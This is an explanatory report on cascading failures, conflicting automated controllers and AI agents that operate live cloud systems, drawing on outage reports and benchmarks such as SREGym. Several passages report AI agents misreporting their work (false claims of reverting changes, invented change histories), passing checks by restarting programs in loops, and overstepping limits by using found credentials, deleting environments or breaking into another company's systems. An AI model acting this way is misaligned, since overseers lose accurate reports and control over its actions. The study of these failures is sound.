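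Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, thinks the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary in Power Magazine, the data-centre engineer Shalin Savalia argues that no individual setting was wrong. He blames a lack of coordination between the data centres and the line equipment, and companies copying designs from one campus to the next. Both explanations fit the 2024 event. A longer tolerance for dips would have kept more sites connected, but choosing that tolerance requires knowing how the utility reconnects its lines. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to write binding standards, and PJM expects rules on tolerating such disturbances in 2027.

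### Failover between language-model providers

Companies that build agents often set up a second model provider to take over if the first fails. *ContinuityBench* tested this with 100 conversations at a time. A gateway sent them to an OpenAI model and switched to another provider when a simulated fault occurred.

In early tests the fallback was a Google model on a free plan that allowed 15 requests a minute. The 100 conversations used up that allowance immediately, and the refused requests were retried together every two seconds. The connection attempts eventually used up the local machine's network sockets, and the gateway crashed. The share of conversations that continued correctly fell to zero.

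The researchers then switched to exponential backoff, starting at one second and adding up to a second of random delay each time. They completed 750 failovers without a dropped connection. But they had also replaced the fallback with an Anthropic model, so the result does not show that random delays made the first fallback usable. *ContinuityBench* calls the limit of 15 requests a minute "fundamentally incompatible" with 100 simultaneous conversations.

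The arithmetic supports that description. The clients retried at most five times, so their waits added up to no more than 36 seconds. In that time the provider could accept at most 30 requests, even if its allowance renewed once, so at least 70 clients would have given up. Adding random delays to retries doesn't increase the provider's capacity. Pandey and Singh, who also wrote *ContinuityBench*, also recommend adding a circuit breaker to the gateway.

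A failover between models can also lose information. When the gateway forwarded only the user's latest message, the new model could not recall a fact from earlier in the conversation in any of the 750 cases. When it forwarded the whole conversation, the model recalled the fact in 744. Similarly, an agent halfway through a repair could lose its record of what it had already tried.

### When an agent can safely move traffic

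An agent can safely move traffic if the destination can do the extra work for as long as the move lasts, and if the agent can reverse it without losing data. For the first condition, it needs to know the destination's current load and the highest load that operators have tested:

requests it can move = (tested limit − current load) ÷ relative work per moved request

Relative work is 1 if a moved request takes as much work as the destination's usual requests, and more than 1 if the destination's cache lacks the data.

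Suppose zone A receives 600 requests a second and is returning errors. Zones B and C also receive 600 each and have a tested limit of 850 each, so together they can take 500 more. If the moved requests need 25% more work at first, the agent can move only 400. If the evening peak will also raise B and C's own traffic to 660 each before anyone can repair A, the agent can move only about 300. It would have to leave the remaining requests in A, refuse them, or wait for more servers.

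The agent also needs to know why zone A is failing. If all three zones use the same overloaded database, moving requests between them won't reduce the database's load. If A is slow because it has too many users, it may still be completing most of their requests, and removing it would lose that capacity. The agent should compare successful requests in each zone and measure the load on shared databases. Processor use and health checks are not enough, as the imaginary shop shows.

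These figures need to be recent, because a cascade can develop within a couple of minutes. The agent should also check whether an automatic controller or another operator is already moving the same traffic. Google advises adding load to a cluster slowly so that its cache can fill. If the agent starts by moving 30 requests a second, it can compare the actual rise in load and delay with its estimate before it moves the rest.

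For a database, the agent must also measure how far behind the replicas are and how long a round trip takes between the applications and the new primary. Read-only traffic can usually move back if the estimate was wrong. Promoting a new primary is much harder to reverse, because users immediately start saving work there. An agent should leave the decision to promote to a person unless the old primary has clearly failed and a nearby replica has all its changes.

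## Conflicting automatic controllers and several agents on one system

An agent can calculate spare capacity correctly and still cause an overload if another agent acts on the same figure. Suppose two agents manage different services in a failing zone, and the other zones can take 500 more requests a second in total. Each agent reads that figure and moves 300 requests a second to them. Either move would be safe alone, but together they exceed the spare capacity by 100 requests a second. Large systems had similar conflicts long before AI agents, because many automatic controllers were replacing machines, adjusting capacity and redirecting users at the same time.

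### When each part's repair disturbs the next

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* explains precisely how sound components can destabilise one another. It starts with components that correct themselves after a disturbance, such as a server that works through its queue or a client that resends requests until it gets answers. The researchers measure how far each component is from normal. For the server, this distance is the number of waiting requests beyond what it can complete in one step. A component's own actions never increase its distance, so in reasonable conditions the distance returns to zero.

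The paper defines a metastable fault as a circle of such components in which each can take an action that pushes the next one further from normal or keeps it from recovering. For example, a client that resends its requests lengthens the server's queue, and the server then spends its time on the copies and leaves the client's other requests unanswered.

A system can run for years with such a fault. It fails only if the harmful actions keep happening before the helpful ones. That order depends on scheduling, which here means everything that sets the order of work, including queues, timers and the operating system. The researchers prove that, in their model, a metastable failure cannot occur without a metastable fault. Engineers could therefore rule out such failures by checking each connected pair of components for harmful actions and confirming that these never form a loop.

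This check covers only connections that engineers know about. The paper cites a case in which an air-conditioning failure made a server overheat, so a temperature controller put it to sleep. A load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. Few designers would have included temperature in a model of load.

The researchers criticise the earlier framework of triggers and sustaining effects for describing symptoms, mainly high delay and low goodput. They argue that it leads operators to use blunt remedies such as shedding load, and misses failures with other symptoms. The criticism is partly unfair, because Bronson and colleagues had already identified the feedback loop as the root cause. The new paper adds a definition of the loop that engineers can check, and shows that changing the order of work can sometimes stop a failure without turning users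 away.

### Answering first requests before retries

The paper's main example is a server that completes 35 requests per time step and receives 30 new ones. Clients resend each unanswered request every four steps, with no limit on retries. Suppose a surge has just left 175 requests in the queue. Without retries, the spare capacity of five requests per step would clear the queue in 35 steps. With retries, 30 new requests and 30 copies arrive in each step from the fourth step on, so the queue grows by 25 requests per step.

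The copies also waste capacity. The server takes requests in order, so by the time it reaches a copy, it has already answered the original. Once copies make up half the queue, the server answers only 17 or 18 new requests per step, although 30 arrive.

The researchers fix this by keeping two queues and answering first requests before retries. Only 30 first requests arrive per step, so the backlog of 175 shrinks by five per step no matter how many retries are waiting. After 35 steps, the server answers each new request as it arrives, and clients stop retrying.

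Exponential backoff also ends the loop in this model, because a request that waits 50 steps produces three copies instead of twelve. But it makes a client whose request was lost wait longer before retrying, a delay that the two queues avoid.

The server must be able to recognise a retry, which is one reason Cloudflare decided to label them after its 2025 outage. It must also still have the original request, but if a crash has erased the queue, the retry may be the only copy left. The model also treats a late answer as useful. If clients abandon each attempt after a timeout, as in Zhang and Wang's tests, a server that answers original requests in order, starting with the oldest, could still do useless work.

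### A gaming platform's oscillating servers

The researchers also studied an internal report from a commercial gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called the cluster manager was supposed to keep a minimum number of servers, or workers, active. Active workers sent it regular signals called heartbeats. When a worker's heartbeats stopped, the manager ordered that worker to sleep and woke an idle one.

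After several workers crashed, the number of active workers kept swinging up and down instead of returning to the minimum, even once the crashed workers had recovered. Overloaded workers were missing their heartbeats, so the manager treated them as dead. Waking a worker also took longer than putting one to sleep, perhaps because the platform first had to set up a virtual machine.

Suppose ten workers are active, at least eight are needed to avoid overload, and waking one takes a minute. Three crash, and the manager starts waking three replacements. Twenty seconds later, the seven remaining workers are overloaded and the manager has stopped receiving their heartbeats, so it immediately puts them to sleep and starts waking seven more. When the first three replacements wake, they carry the entire load. They soon miss their heartbeats too, and the manager puts them to sleep before the other seven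 wake. Seven workers are also too few, so the cycle starts again.

The researchers modeled the manager and its workers in Nyx, a language they designed for studying such failures. They ran 1,000 simulations with 40 workers and random disturbances, which took about three minutes, and mapped how the system tended to move from each state. It recovered from some states but moved further from recovery in others. A designer could have seen the risk on that map before the incident, but only if the model already included the missed heartbeats and the slow wake-ups.

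They then redesigned the manager to wake replacements before it puts any silent worker to sleep. It keeps the silent worker running for longer than the wake-up time plus the heartbeat timeout, which means more than 70 seconds if the wake-up time is 60 seconds and the timeout is ten. If no idle worker is available, it leaves the silent one active and tries again later. In the example, the seven overloaded workers would still be running when the first three replacements arrived, bringing the total back to ten.

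The proof that this design recovers has three steps. First, the manager always has enough wake-ups in progress to make up the shortfall. Second, the delay ensures that no worker goes to sleep before those wake-ups finish. Third, once the minimum number of workers is active, none is overloaded, so heartbeats return and the manager stops sending sleep commands.

The proof assumes that:

- the disturbance ends and all crashed workers recover
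- the minimum number of workers is enough to prevent overload, and overload ends the moment that number is active
- messages about workers' states arrive reliably
- the manager itself is not overloaded, and its designers know how long a wake-up takes

The second assumption may fail in practice because real overload can outlast its cause. The redesign also has drawbacks. In the example, 17 workers would run briefly, and a worker that was really broken might keep receiving users' requests for more than a minute. But the designers could make the manager safe without knowing why heartbeats were missing.

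### Amazon Web Services, October 19–20, 2025

The October 2025 outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region began when two copies of the same program conflicted. It continued for hours after engineers repaired that damage, because other automatic systems then disrupted one another. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates the outage from 11:48 p.m. to 2:20 p.m. the next day, Pacific time.

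AWS automatically updates the network addresses of its database service, DynamoDB. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a plan listing the load balancers that should receive the service's traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, work independently in separate zones and apply these plans to the DNS records. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

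That night, one Enactor was unusually slow because it had to retry several updates. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them and began deleting much older ones. At the same time, the slow Enactor replaced the newer plan for DynamoDB's main regional address with its own old one, because its check had been correct when made but was now out of date. The other Enactor then deleted that old plan in its clean-up, which removed every network address from the record. This also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

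Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team later described a race between three Enactors, with unusual delays in acquiring locks, according to DEV Community's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. AWS's written report mentions only two Enactors.

The empty DNS record was the trigger, but it lasted only 2 hours and 37 minutes, less than a fifth of the whole outage:

| Pacific time | Problem | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|
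| 11:48 p.m. – 2:25 a.m. | DynamoDB's DNS record was empty | Restored it by hand |
| 2:25 – 5:28 a.m. | A server manager could not renew its leases | Limited new work and restarted some of the manager's machines |
| 6:21 – 10:36 a.m. | New servers waited for network settings | Reduced the load on the system that sends them |
| 5:30 a.m. – 2:09 p.m. | Health checks removed working capacity | Switched off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. |

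The server manager belongs to EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers. For each physical machine, it holds a lease, a temporary record that it must keep renewing. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired while the DNS record was empty. Customers' existing servers kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on machines without a lease.

When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew the expired leases across the region. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and more attempts joined the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure, because the repeated attempts kept the manager overloaded after the trigger had gone. AWS had no established procedure for it. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting some of the manager's machines to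 clear their queues.

Once EC2 could start servers again, another system had to send them network settings and process changes that had built up overnight. AWS describes a large backlog in that system but no feedback loop. New servers started but had no working network connection until their settings arrived.

Because of this delay, the health-check system for AWS's load balancers brought new servers into service before their network settings had arrived, so checks failed even when the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. As results alternated between failure and success, AWS's automation repeatedly removed capacity and put it back. These changes increased the load on the health-check system, which slowed the checks and set off automatic failovers between zones. The failovers removed more working capacity, leaving some applications without enough. Engineers turned off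 automatic failover, which let them return all the healthy capacity to service.

Other automatic repairs made the outage worse. Failed health checks led AWS to shut down some of the servers behind Lambda, its service for running short programs, while replacements were hard to start. In Redshift, its data-analysis service, automation tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired. It could not start the new machines, so the affected databases stayed locked mid-change and could not answer queries. Engineers did not finish restoring them until 4:05 a.m. on October 21.

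AWS switched off the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, and to test recovery of the lease system.

### Agents that act on old information

Agents can conflict in the same way the two Enactors did. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (2026) describes cloud systems in which people and agents plan separately, each with a limited view, and then change the same infrastructure. Agents assigned to different parts of a system can still conflict, because those parts may share capacity or depend on the same service.

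*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a conflict, recorded on a live test cluster. A faulty release had left three services running a bad software version, and one agent had to find and repair them. Another agent had to prepare a canary, a trial copy of one of those services that would later receive a small share of users' traffic. The repair agent listed the services before the canary existed. The release agent then read the bad version and built the canary from it, about two seconds before the repair agent corrected the original. Both agents reported success, but the canary had the bad software, and it set off no alarm because it was not yet running.

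If either agent had finished before the other began, the canary would have had the right version. Checking each command individually would probably have revealed nothing wrong, because each was reasonable given what the agent had read.

Lyu and colleagues repeated the test on ten pairs of tasks, with ten trials each. Agents working at the same time without coordination reached a correct result in only 13% of trials. The researchers then had their software tell each agent when another agent changed something it had read. The agent decided whether the change mattered and corrected only the affected work. This raised the success rate to about 95%, and the agents still finished 1.4 times as fast as when they worked one after another. The researchers designed every pair to conflict, so the 13% is a poor guide to ordinary work. The failures were incorrect settings rather than overloads.

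### Agents that reverse each other's changes

Agents with different goals can also keep reversing each other's changes. *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), an opinion article by Joe Vaccaro in SiliconANGLE, describes a hypothetical case in which one agent doubles a database's capacity, another removes the apparent excess to save money, and a third sends the database more traffic. The database fails within two minutes. Vaccaro is a vice president at Cisco, which sells products for monitoring such systems. He also describes AWS's two DNS programs as each working correctly, whereas AWS calls their race a latent defect in the system. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) also relies on invented scenarios for its account of agents disrupting a power grid.

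Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) tested two opposing controllers on a 5G network with a simulated radio in *Taming the Agentic RAN*. One gave a group of users a larger share of the network when their messages took longer than 18 milliseconds. The other saved energy by reducing the total capacity in use when too much of it was idle. Both followed fixed rules and did not use AI models, so that any instability would come from how they interacted.

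Both controllers acted every five seconds, but the effects of a change took about seven seconds to show up in their data. A controller in this position may repeat a correction because it cannot yet see that the last one worked. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang derive a minimum size for the resulting swings:

smallest swing = step size × (delay ÷ time between actions, rounded up)

With steps of two resource blocks, the units into which the network divides its capacity, this gives a predicted swing of 2 × 2 = 4 blocks. When the researchers repeated the load pattern within each run, total capacity changed by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs. The swings returned in three runs but reached the predicted size in only one.

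The researchers then added an arbiter, a program that approves or rejects each change. It rejected changes that would give users more capacity than the current total, and changes to any setting altered in the last eight seconds. With the arbiter, the average swing in total capacity after the start of each run fell from 8.4 blocks to 0.4. Nearly all the rejections (537 of 548) came from the capacity rule, so the test gives little evidence of how much the eight-second wait helped.

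The evidence that neither controller causes the swings alone is weak. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang ran the first controller by itself, but it could not change total capacity, and they report no run with only the energy-saving controller. A second group of users fell short of its speed target in 40% of measurements with both controllers and in 55% with the first one alone, so the conflict was not the main cause of that harm. The arbiter cut the figure to 0.3%, but it did not help the first group, whose messages were late in most measurements in every test version.

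### Identical agents and one shared signal

Copies of the same model may also respond to a signal in the same way. Suppose ten agents each manage a service that sends 100 requests a second to zone A, and zones B and C can each take 500 more. An alarm reports errors in A, so each agent moves its traffic to another zone. The traffic fits if five agents choose B and five choose C, but if all ten choose B, that zone receives twice the extra traffic it can handle while C's spare capacity goes unused.

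*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports this behaviour in a simulation with two servers. Server A could complete six jobs per round and server B two. Sixteen copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna each had one job, and after each round they saw how many requests each server had received and rejected. All 16 chose A first. The ten whose requests failed all switched to B, and the eight still waiting then all went back to A. The same thing happened in all 12 groups. The agents needed four rounds for work that the servers could have completed in two. When the researchers hid the request counts, the agents finished sooner.

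In another test, nine agents learned that server A had recovered from a failure. Each had one last chance to complete its job:

jobs completed = smaller of 6 and requests to A + smaller of 2 and requests to B

Sending seven requests to A and two to B would complete eight jobs, while sending all nine to A would complete only six. Agents choosing independently and at random could average at most 7.4 jobs, by each choosing A about 74% of the time. Four of the five models tested sent nearly every valid request to A and completed about six jobs. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many to B and completed 4.9.

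Giving each agent a different number, with no explanation, raised the average to 7.25 jobs for both GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini. When all nine agents in a group received the same number, the averages were 5.1 and 5.5. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 hardly responded to the numbers. Assigning each agent a destination in advance would be more dependable, but someone would have to update the assignments as capacity changed.

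In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose repeatedly between two identical roads. When the agents were told which road had been less crowded the day before, the average journey took 64 minutes, close to the best possible 60. When the message also warned that many drivers were expected to switch to that road, about 96% of agents chose the other one, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Groups of people who received the same warning stayed near an even split. Two other model families shifted in the same direction as GPT but did not settle on one road.

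Using a mix of models may not solve the problem. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), diverse groups of learning agents overloaded a scarce resource more often than baseline agents that chose at random. But the main tests used very small, old models, and the baseline agents' odds were set to match the resource's capacity, which the learning agents did not know.

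All these experiments used games or simulations, so they can't show how often agents collide in live systems. *HiveMind* (2026) reports a small real case in which 11 agents shared one account with a model provider and one network gateway, and three of them stopped after connection errors. This was not an outage of a service that other people relied on.

### One shared record for each incident

Agents can avoid some conflicts by recording what they are doing where the others can see it. The team behind Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, also uses agents to investigate alarms in its live service. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a program that starts a separate agent for every ticket. One fault can set off many alarms, so several agents may investigate it at once and each ask another team for help.

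To prevent this, the agents share a tracker that uses conditional writes, which a database accepts only if a stated condition is true. An agent can record a request for help on the condition that no request exists yet for the same incident. If ten agents try this, the database accepts one record and rejects the other nine, so the other team receives one ticket instead of ten. Reading the tracker first and writing to it afterwards would be less safe, because all ten agents might read it before any of them wrote.

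The tracker works only if the agents recognise they are looking at the same incident. It also doesn't stop all ten from running their own searches, which could add load to an already struggling system. The tracker coordinates requests for help but not repairs, because Kiro's agents have read-only access to the AWS accounts they investigate.

Agents that make repairs would need a shared record of the capacity each intends to use. In the example at the start of this section, the first agent would reserve 300 of the 500 spare requests a second before moving any traffic. The second would then find only 200 left. The reservation would have to stay in place until the moved traffic appeared in the load measurements, or the second agent could count the reserved capacity as spare.

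## What is known of AI agents operating live systems

Kiro's agents cannot change the AWS accounts they investigate, but AWS and Microsoft both sell agents that can make repairs. If its owner allows it, Microsoft's agent can restart or resize servers without asking anyone. There is little public evidence of how such agents behave. One detailed test used models from early 2026, and Amazon disputes press accounts of what AI tools did in its outages.

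### What operations agents may change

Investigating an incident requires the fewest permissions. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes smaller teams using agents to find root causes and speed up patching. Somarouthu gives an example from the Kiro team, which got an alarm at 2:33 one Sunday morning that a model's answers were stopping partway through. An agent tested several explanations and posted a diagnosis within 14 minutes, so the engineer on call only had to decide what to do next. In this team's work, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information, and the rest change something, such as a ticket.

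Somarouthu describes these reads as safe. They can't restart or delete anything, but they add load, especially because the lead agent hands parts of its search to a group of faster, cheaper agents.

AWS sells an AI agent called DevOps Agent. In December 2025, AWS advised customers to give it only read permissions. The agent gained the ability to make changes on August 25, 2026, according to Takayama's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (2026). The owner must turn this feature on and create a role that caps the agent's permissions. AWS offers a standard policy for the role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), for changes that an operator has approved. Takayama found that the policy allows nearly everything except managing accounts and identities.

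Other rules restrict the agent much more. According to AWS's *ApprovalAction*, the agent pauses before such a change until a person approves or rejects it. Approval gives the agent temporary permission for only that operation. The operation must also be on a list that AWS maintains, and the agent refuses to delete resources even if a person approves.

Takayama tested the agent on two faults in a demonstration system. It could not restore a missing firewall rule because that operation was not on the list, but it added a missing network route after Takayama approved the change. A new route redirects traffic, so its effect can depend on the capacity at the destination. AWS may have relaxed its rules since then. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) covered an announcement about autonomous agents on December 1.

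Microsoft says its Azure SRE Agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its permissions cover, including those that restart an application or resize a server, except commands that delete or remove things. The agent also has no access to the service that stores passwords and keys. It starts with read-only permission, but Microsoft says an administrator can grant it more or authorise a single action with their own credentials.

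In Review mode, the agent proposes each change to Azure and waits for approval. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and then reports it. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, but a new incident response plan starts in Autonomous mode. If an owner grants write permissions and keeps that default, the agent can restart production servers without approval.

Both companies prohibit deletion outright but allow some actions that could overload a system. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, the agent asks for permission to restart an application whose memory use has reached 94%. It notes that there have been no recent releases and that a restart fixed a similar problem before. The request omits the load on other servers and the warm state that the restart would discard. An engineer would need to look up both to know whether the restart was safe.

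Budichenko (2026) argues, in slides for a USENIX conference, that human review doesn't work because people rubber-stamp AI suggestions. Budichenko recommends trusting agents with tasks such as sorting alerts and initial analysis.

### How well agents repair failures

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, May 2026) tested agents on 90 failures in live test systems. It runs applications such as a hotel-booking site on a Kubernetes cluster and sends them simulated user traffic. The researchers introduce a fault, and the agent has up to 30 minutes to diagnose and repair it. The agent can read measurements and logs, trace individual requests, and run Kubernetes commands that change the system.

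A language model scores the agent's diagnosis with a checklist of nine questions. Its verdict matched a human expert's in 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. Separate programs check whether the system has recovered.

The researchers tested Stratus, a research agent built for operations work, and two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each attempted every problem three times:

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Neither |
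|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 12.5% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 14.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 19.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 46.6% |

The last column can be calculated from the other three. A correct diagnosis made a repair more likely but did not guarantee it. After a wrong diagnosis, agents still repaired the system in 22% to 62% of runs, sometimes by applying a familiar repair to a familiar symptom.

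Live systems usually have several small things wrong at once, so the researchers repeated the tests with unrelated disturbances, such as brief network delays. Every agent made fewer correct diagnoses, with a drop of about ten percentage points for the three stronger combinations of agent and model. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 61.1% of failures, down from 78.5%, while Claude Code repaired about as many as before.

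These scores probably understate what current agents can do. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 series. Developers of newer operations agents have used SREGym, as Datadog did for its Scout 1.0 model in October 2026.

### A retry storm as a test

One SREGym problem reproduces a retry storm in the hotel-booking application. The researchers configure its components to abandon requests to each other after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times. They then send 3,000 requests a second, which leaves the service vulnerable. A short burst of other work on the processors makes requests time out, and the retries keep the service overloaded after the burst ends.

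With these settings, one call can produce 31 attempts, so 3,000 calls a second could in principle become 93,000 attempts a second. If the components retry without pausing, all 31 attempts, at 0.05 seconds each, fit into 1.55 seconds. The retry load could therefore peak before an agent had read its first log. Codex, the fastest agent in the study, took just over six minutes on average to repair a failure, counting each run that hit the time limit as 30 minutes.

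Each metastable problem in SREGym combines two faults. One is easy to see, such as the retry setting. The other, a limit on processor time or memory, removes spare capacity without producing errors, so an agent can find it only by reading the configuration. Clark and colleagues call the retry setting the trigger, although in Bronson and colleagues' terms it supplies the sustaining effect. The intended repair is to remove the limit and then restart the application to clear the accumulated retries.

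The agents reliably found the visible fault but almost never found the limit. Codex found the limit in one run but dismissed the visible fault as a side effect. No agent identified both causes in any run. Some restored service anyway by correcting the visible fault and restarting the application. If they left the limit in place, the service would still have too little spare capacity for the next load spike.

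In another problem, a setting made programs collect garbage too often on servers with limited capacity. One agent saw a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two components and blamed an artificial network delay that did not exist. The agent never checked the garbage-collection setting or restarted the programs, so the loop continued.

The metastable problems are among 13 whose failure types were new in SREGym, a group that also includes hardware faults. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 both diagnosed and repaired only 17.9% of failures in this group, compared with 63.7% of those from older benchmarks. Each problem was attempted three times, for a total of 39 runs, so a single run changes a score by 2.6 percentage points. Claude Code succeeded in 11 of 39 runs without added disturbances and 19 of 39 with them. The disturbances should not have helped, so chance may explain a difference of that size.

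### Restarts and repeated attempts

Claude Code and Codex often tried restarts, and the Kubernetes command they used for this made up 29% to 40% of their commands that changed the system. Stratus more often edited settings. A restart is part of the right repair for a metastable failure, but it can also hide a fault. Clark and colleagues point out that an agent could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in an earlier benchmark, ITBench, by restarting programs in a loop until the alert cleared. Training an agent on those problems would reward it for restarting programs without finding the cause. SREGym avoids this by checking that the fault itself is gone.

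Agents also took more actions when they had misdiagnosed the problem. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.9 repair attempts after a correct diagnosis and 3.8 after a wrong one, and its reads of the system's state during repair rose from 17 to 66. If the control plane is overloaded, those reads slow it further. Stratus can undo a failed attempt before trying again, which Clark and colleagues credit for its high repair rate. An agent without that ability could leave several failed changes in the system.

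SREGym scores the state of the system after the agent has finished. An agent that made a failure worse for ten minutes before repairing it would score the same as one that repaired it immediately. The published success rates therefore don't measure how often agents do harm while they work.

### What users of coding assistants report

Coding assistants also run commands on live systems, and some users report failures publicly. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 reports from the issue trackers of 13 AI coding systems. Three language models voted on which reports described safety failures, leaving 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547. One report could count in several categories:

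| Category | What it describes | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System degradation | Consequence | 411 | 75.1% |
| Data loss | Consequence | 170 | 31.1% |
| Financial loss | Consequence | 48 | 8.8% |
| Destructive operations | Agent's action | 134 | 24.5% |
| Resource exhaustion | Agent's action | 14 | 2.6% |
| Resource overprovisioning | Agent's action | 2 | 0.4% |

The figure for system degradation includes failures other than overloads. In the paper's example, an assistant caused a crash by adding a software library without checking that it would run on Cloudflare's platform, and the developer had to roll back the release in an emergency.

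Resource exhaustion, which includes memory leaks and endless loops, is closer to a load spike. In one of the 14 cases, an assistant detected that a process was using 401% of a processor, or about four full cores, and then started more background servers. One of the overprovisioning cases involved a database that cost $375 a month and held 35 megabytes of data. The service kept running, but the developer wasted about $2,400 before noticing six months later.

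Al Hasan and Biswas warn that their data can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because it contains only confirmed failures. Most of the reports come from a few popular tools, especially Claude Code, and many date from the second half of 2025. Developers have released newer models since.

Issue trackers are also a poor place to look for overloads. A developer whose files disappear during a session can see that the assistant probably deleted them. But if an assistant starts a backfill that slows another team's database, the people affected may not know an AI was involved, so they would have no reason to complain to its maker. The 14 reports are therefore weak evidence that agents rarely cause overloads.

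### Amazon's outages and a faulty query

A December 2025 outage at Amazon shows how difficult it can be to establish what an AI tool contributed. A service that AWS customers use to track their spending failed in one region in mainland China. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that the interruption had lasted 13 hours. According to its sources, engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro normally prompts for approval before acting.

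That incident involved deletion, so a rule like the ones AWS and Microsoft apply to their operations agents could have stopped it. Amazon's retail outages in March 2026, one of which kept customers from shopping for nearly six hours, did not involve deletion. Internal documents obtained by the Financial Times and Business Insider listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a series of incidents. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki page.

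Clark and colleagues cite Business Insider's report as evidence that AI-generated code is already causing outages, but Amazon's reply contradicts this. If Amazon is right, checking the agent's tool calls would not have helped in that case, because the agent only gave advice and a person made the harmful change.

In *A tale of two incident responses*, an engineer at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, describes a clearer case. The engineer used AI to write a database query to analyse how customers used a product. The query worked in a test environment and passed automated checks and a thorough human review, but then broke the production database. The production system must have differed from the test environment in some relevant way, perhaps in the amount of data or the load. The company's AI assistant traced the problem in eight minutes, while the engineer on call took 28.

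These cases involve a deletion, bad advice and a faulty query, and in two of them a person put the AI's work into effect. They don't show that an agent has caused a retry storm, a harmful cache flush or a cascading failover.

### Why an agent's part may go unrecorded

Incident reports usually explain what failed and how engineers restored it. A report that a configuration change emptied a cache would be accurate whether a person, a script or an agent made the change. GitHub's reports, for example, describe the load on its systems in detail but don't specify how much of it came from agents.

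Logs may not show whether an agent was involved either. Azure SRE Agent's audit trail records its identity, the operation, the reason and the result. But a coding assistant on an engineer's computer often works with that engineer's permissions, so the servers it changes may record only the engineer's name. In one report collected by Al Hasan and Biswas, an assistant debugging an authorisation error found credentials in a local file and used them in its requests. The receiving server's log would show valid credentials, so someone reading it might never suspect an agent.

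Investigators also can't rely on an agent's account of what it did. Al Hasan and Biswas found 86 reports of assistants claiming, without evidence, to have done something. In one, the assistant said it had reversed a configuration change that was still in place. Another 53 reports involved invented evidence, such as a false history of changes. Engineers who copy an agent's summary into their report may copy such errors too.

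Delay makes it even harder to connect an outage to an agent's change. A change made on a quiet Friday may do no visible harm until users return, as in the 2021 Azure outage. The engineers who respond may restore service by limiting traffic without finding the change. Even if they find it, the record of the agent's session may be gone.

Companies also have an interest in how people describe these incidents. Amazon sells Kiro, so blaming the engineer's permissions protects its product, while a newspaper has a better story if an AI caused the outage. Both accounts of the December incident can be partly right, because the agent needed the permissions to do the damage.

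### Should agents respond first?

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) responds to Boris Tane, who argues that agents can already do most of the work of on-call engineers. Tane proposes that agents receive every alert, investigate it and repair what they can. They would call a person only when a problem is new to them, and would present the evidence they had collected. Tane doubts that most teams will do this, but has started a company based on the idea.

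The Kiro team's experience partly supports this argument. An agent can collect evidence at 2:33 in the morning faster than a person who has just woken up, and Grafana's assistant was also faster than the engineer. But Kiro's agents have only investigated incidents in the AWS accounts, so their record isn't evidence of how well they would make repairs.

Hochstein expects some teams to follow Tane's advice and agents to resolve many incidents, but disagrees with Tane about the incidents agents can't resolve. Hochstein sees operations as a control problem, in which the controller must be complex enough to deal with every state the system can enter. The complexity that lets an agent handle many kinds of fault also makes its behaviour hard for people to predict. As evidence, Hochstein cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, pursuing their goals in ways that no reasonable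 colleague would.

Hochstein fears an incident in which agents try to repair a problem they don't understand and make it worse. They call a person only after several failed attempts, or someone notices the trouble independently. That person has to understand the original fault, the effects of each attempted repair, and what the agents might do next. The agents may still be making changes while the person tries to undo earlier ones.

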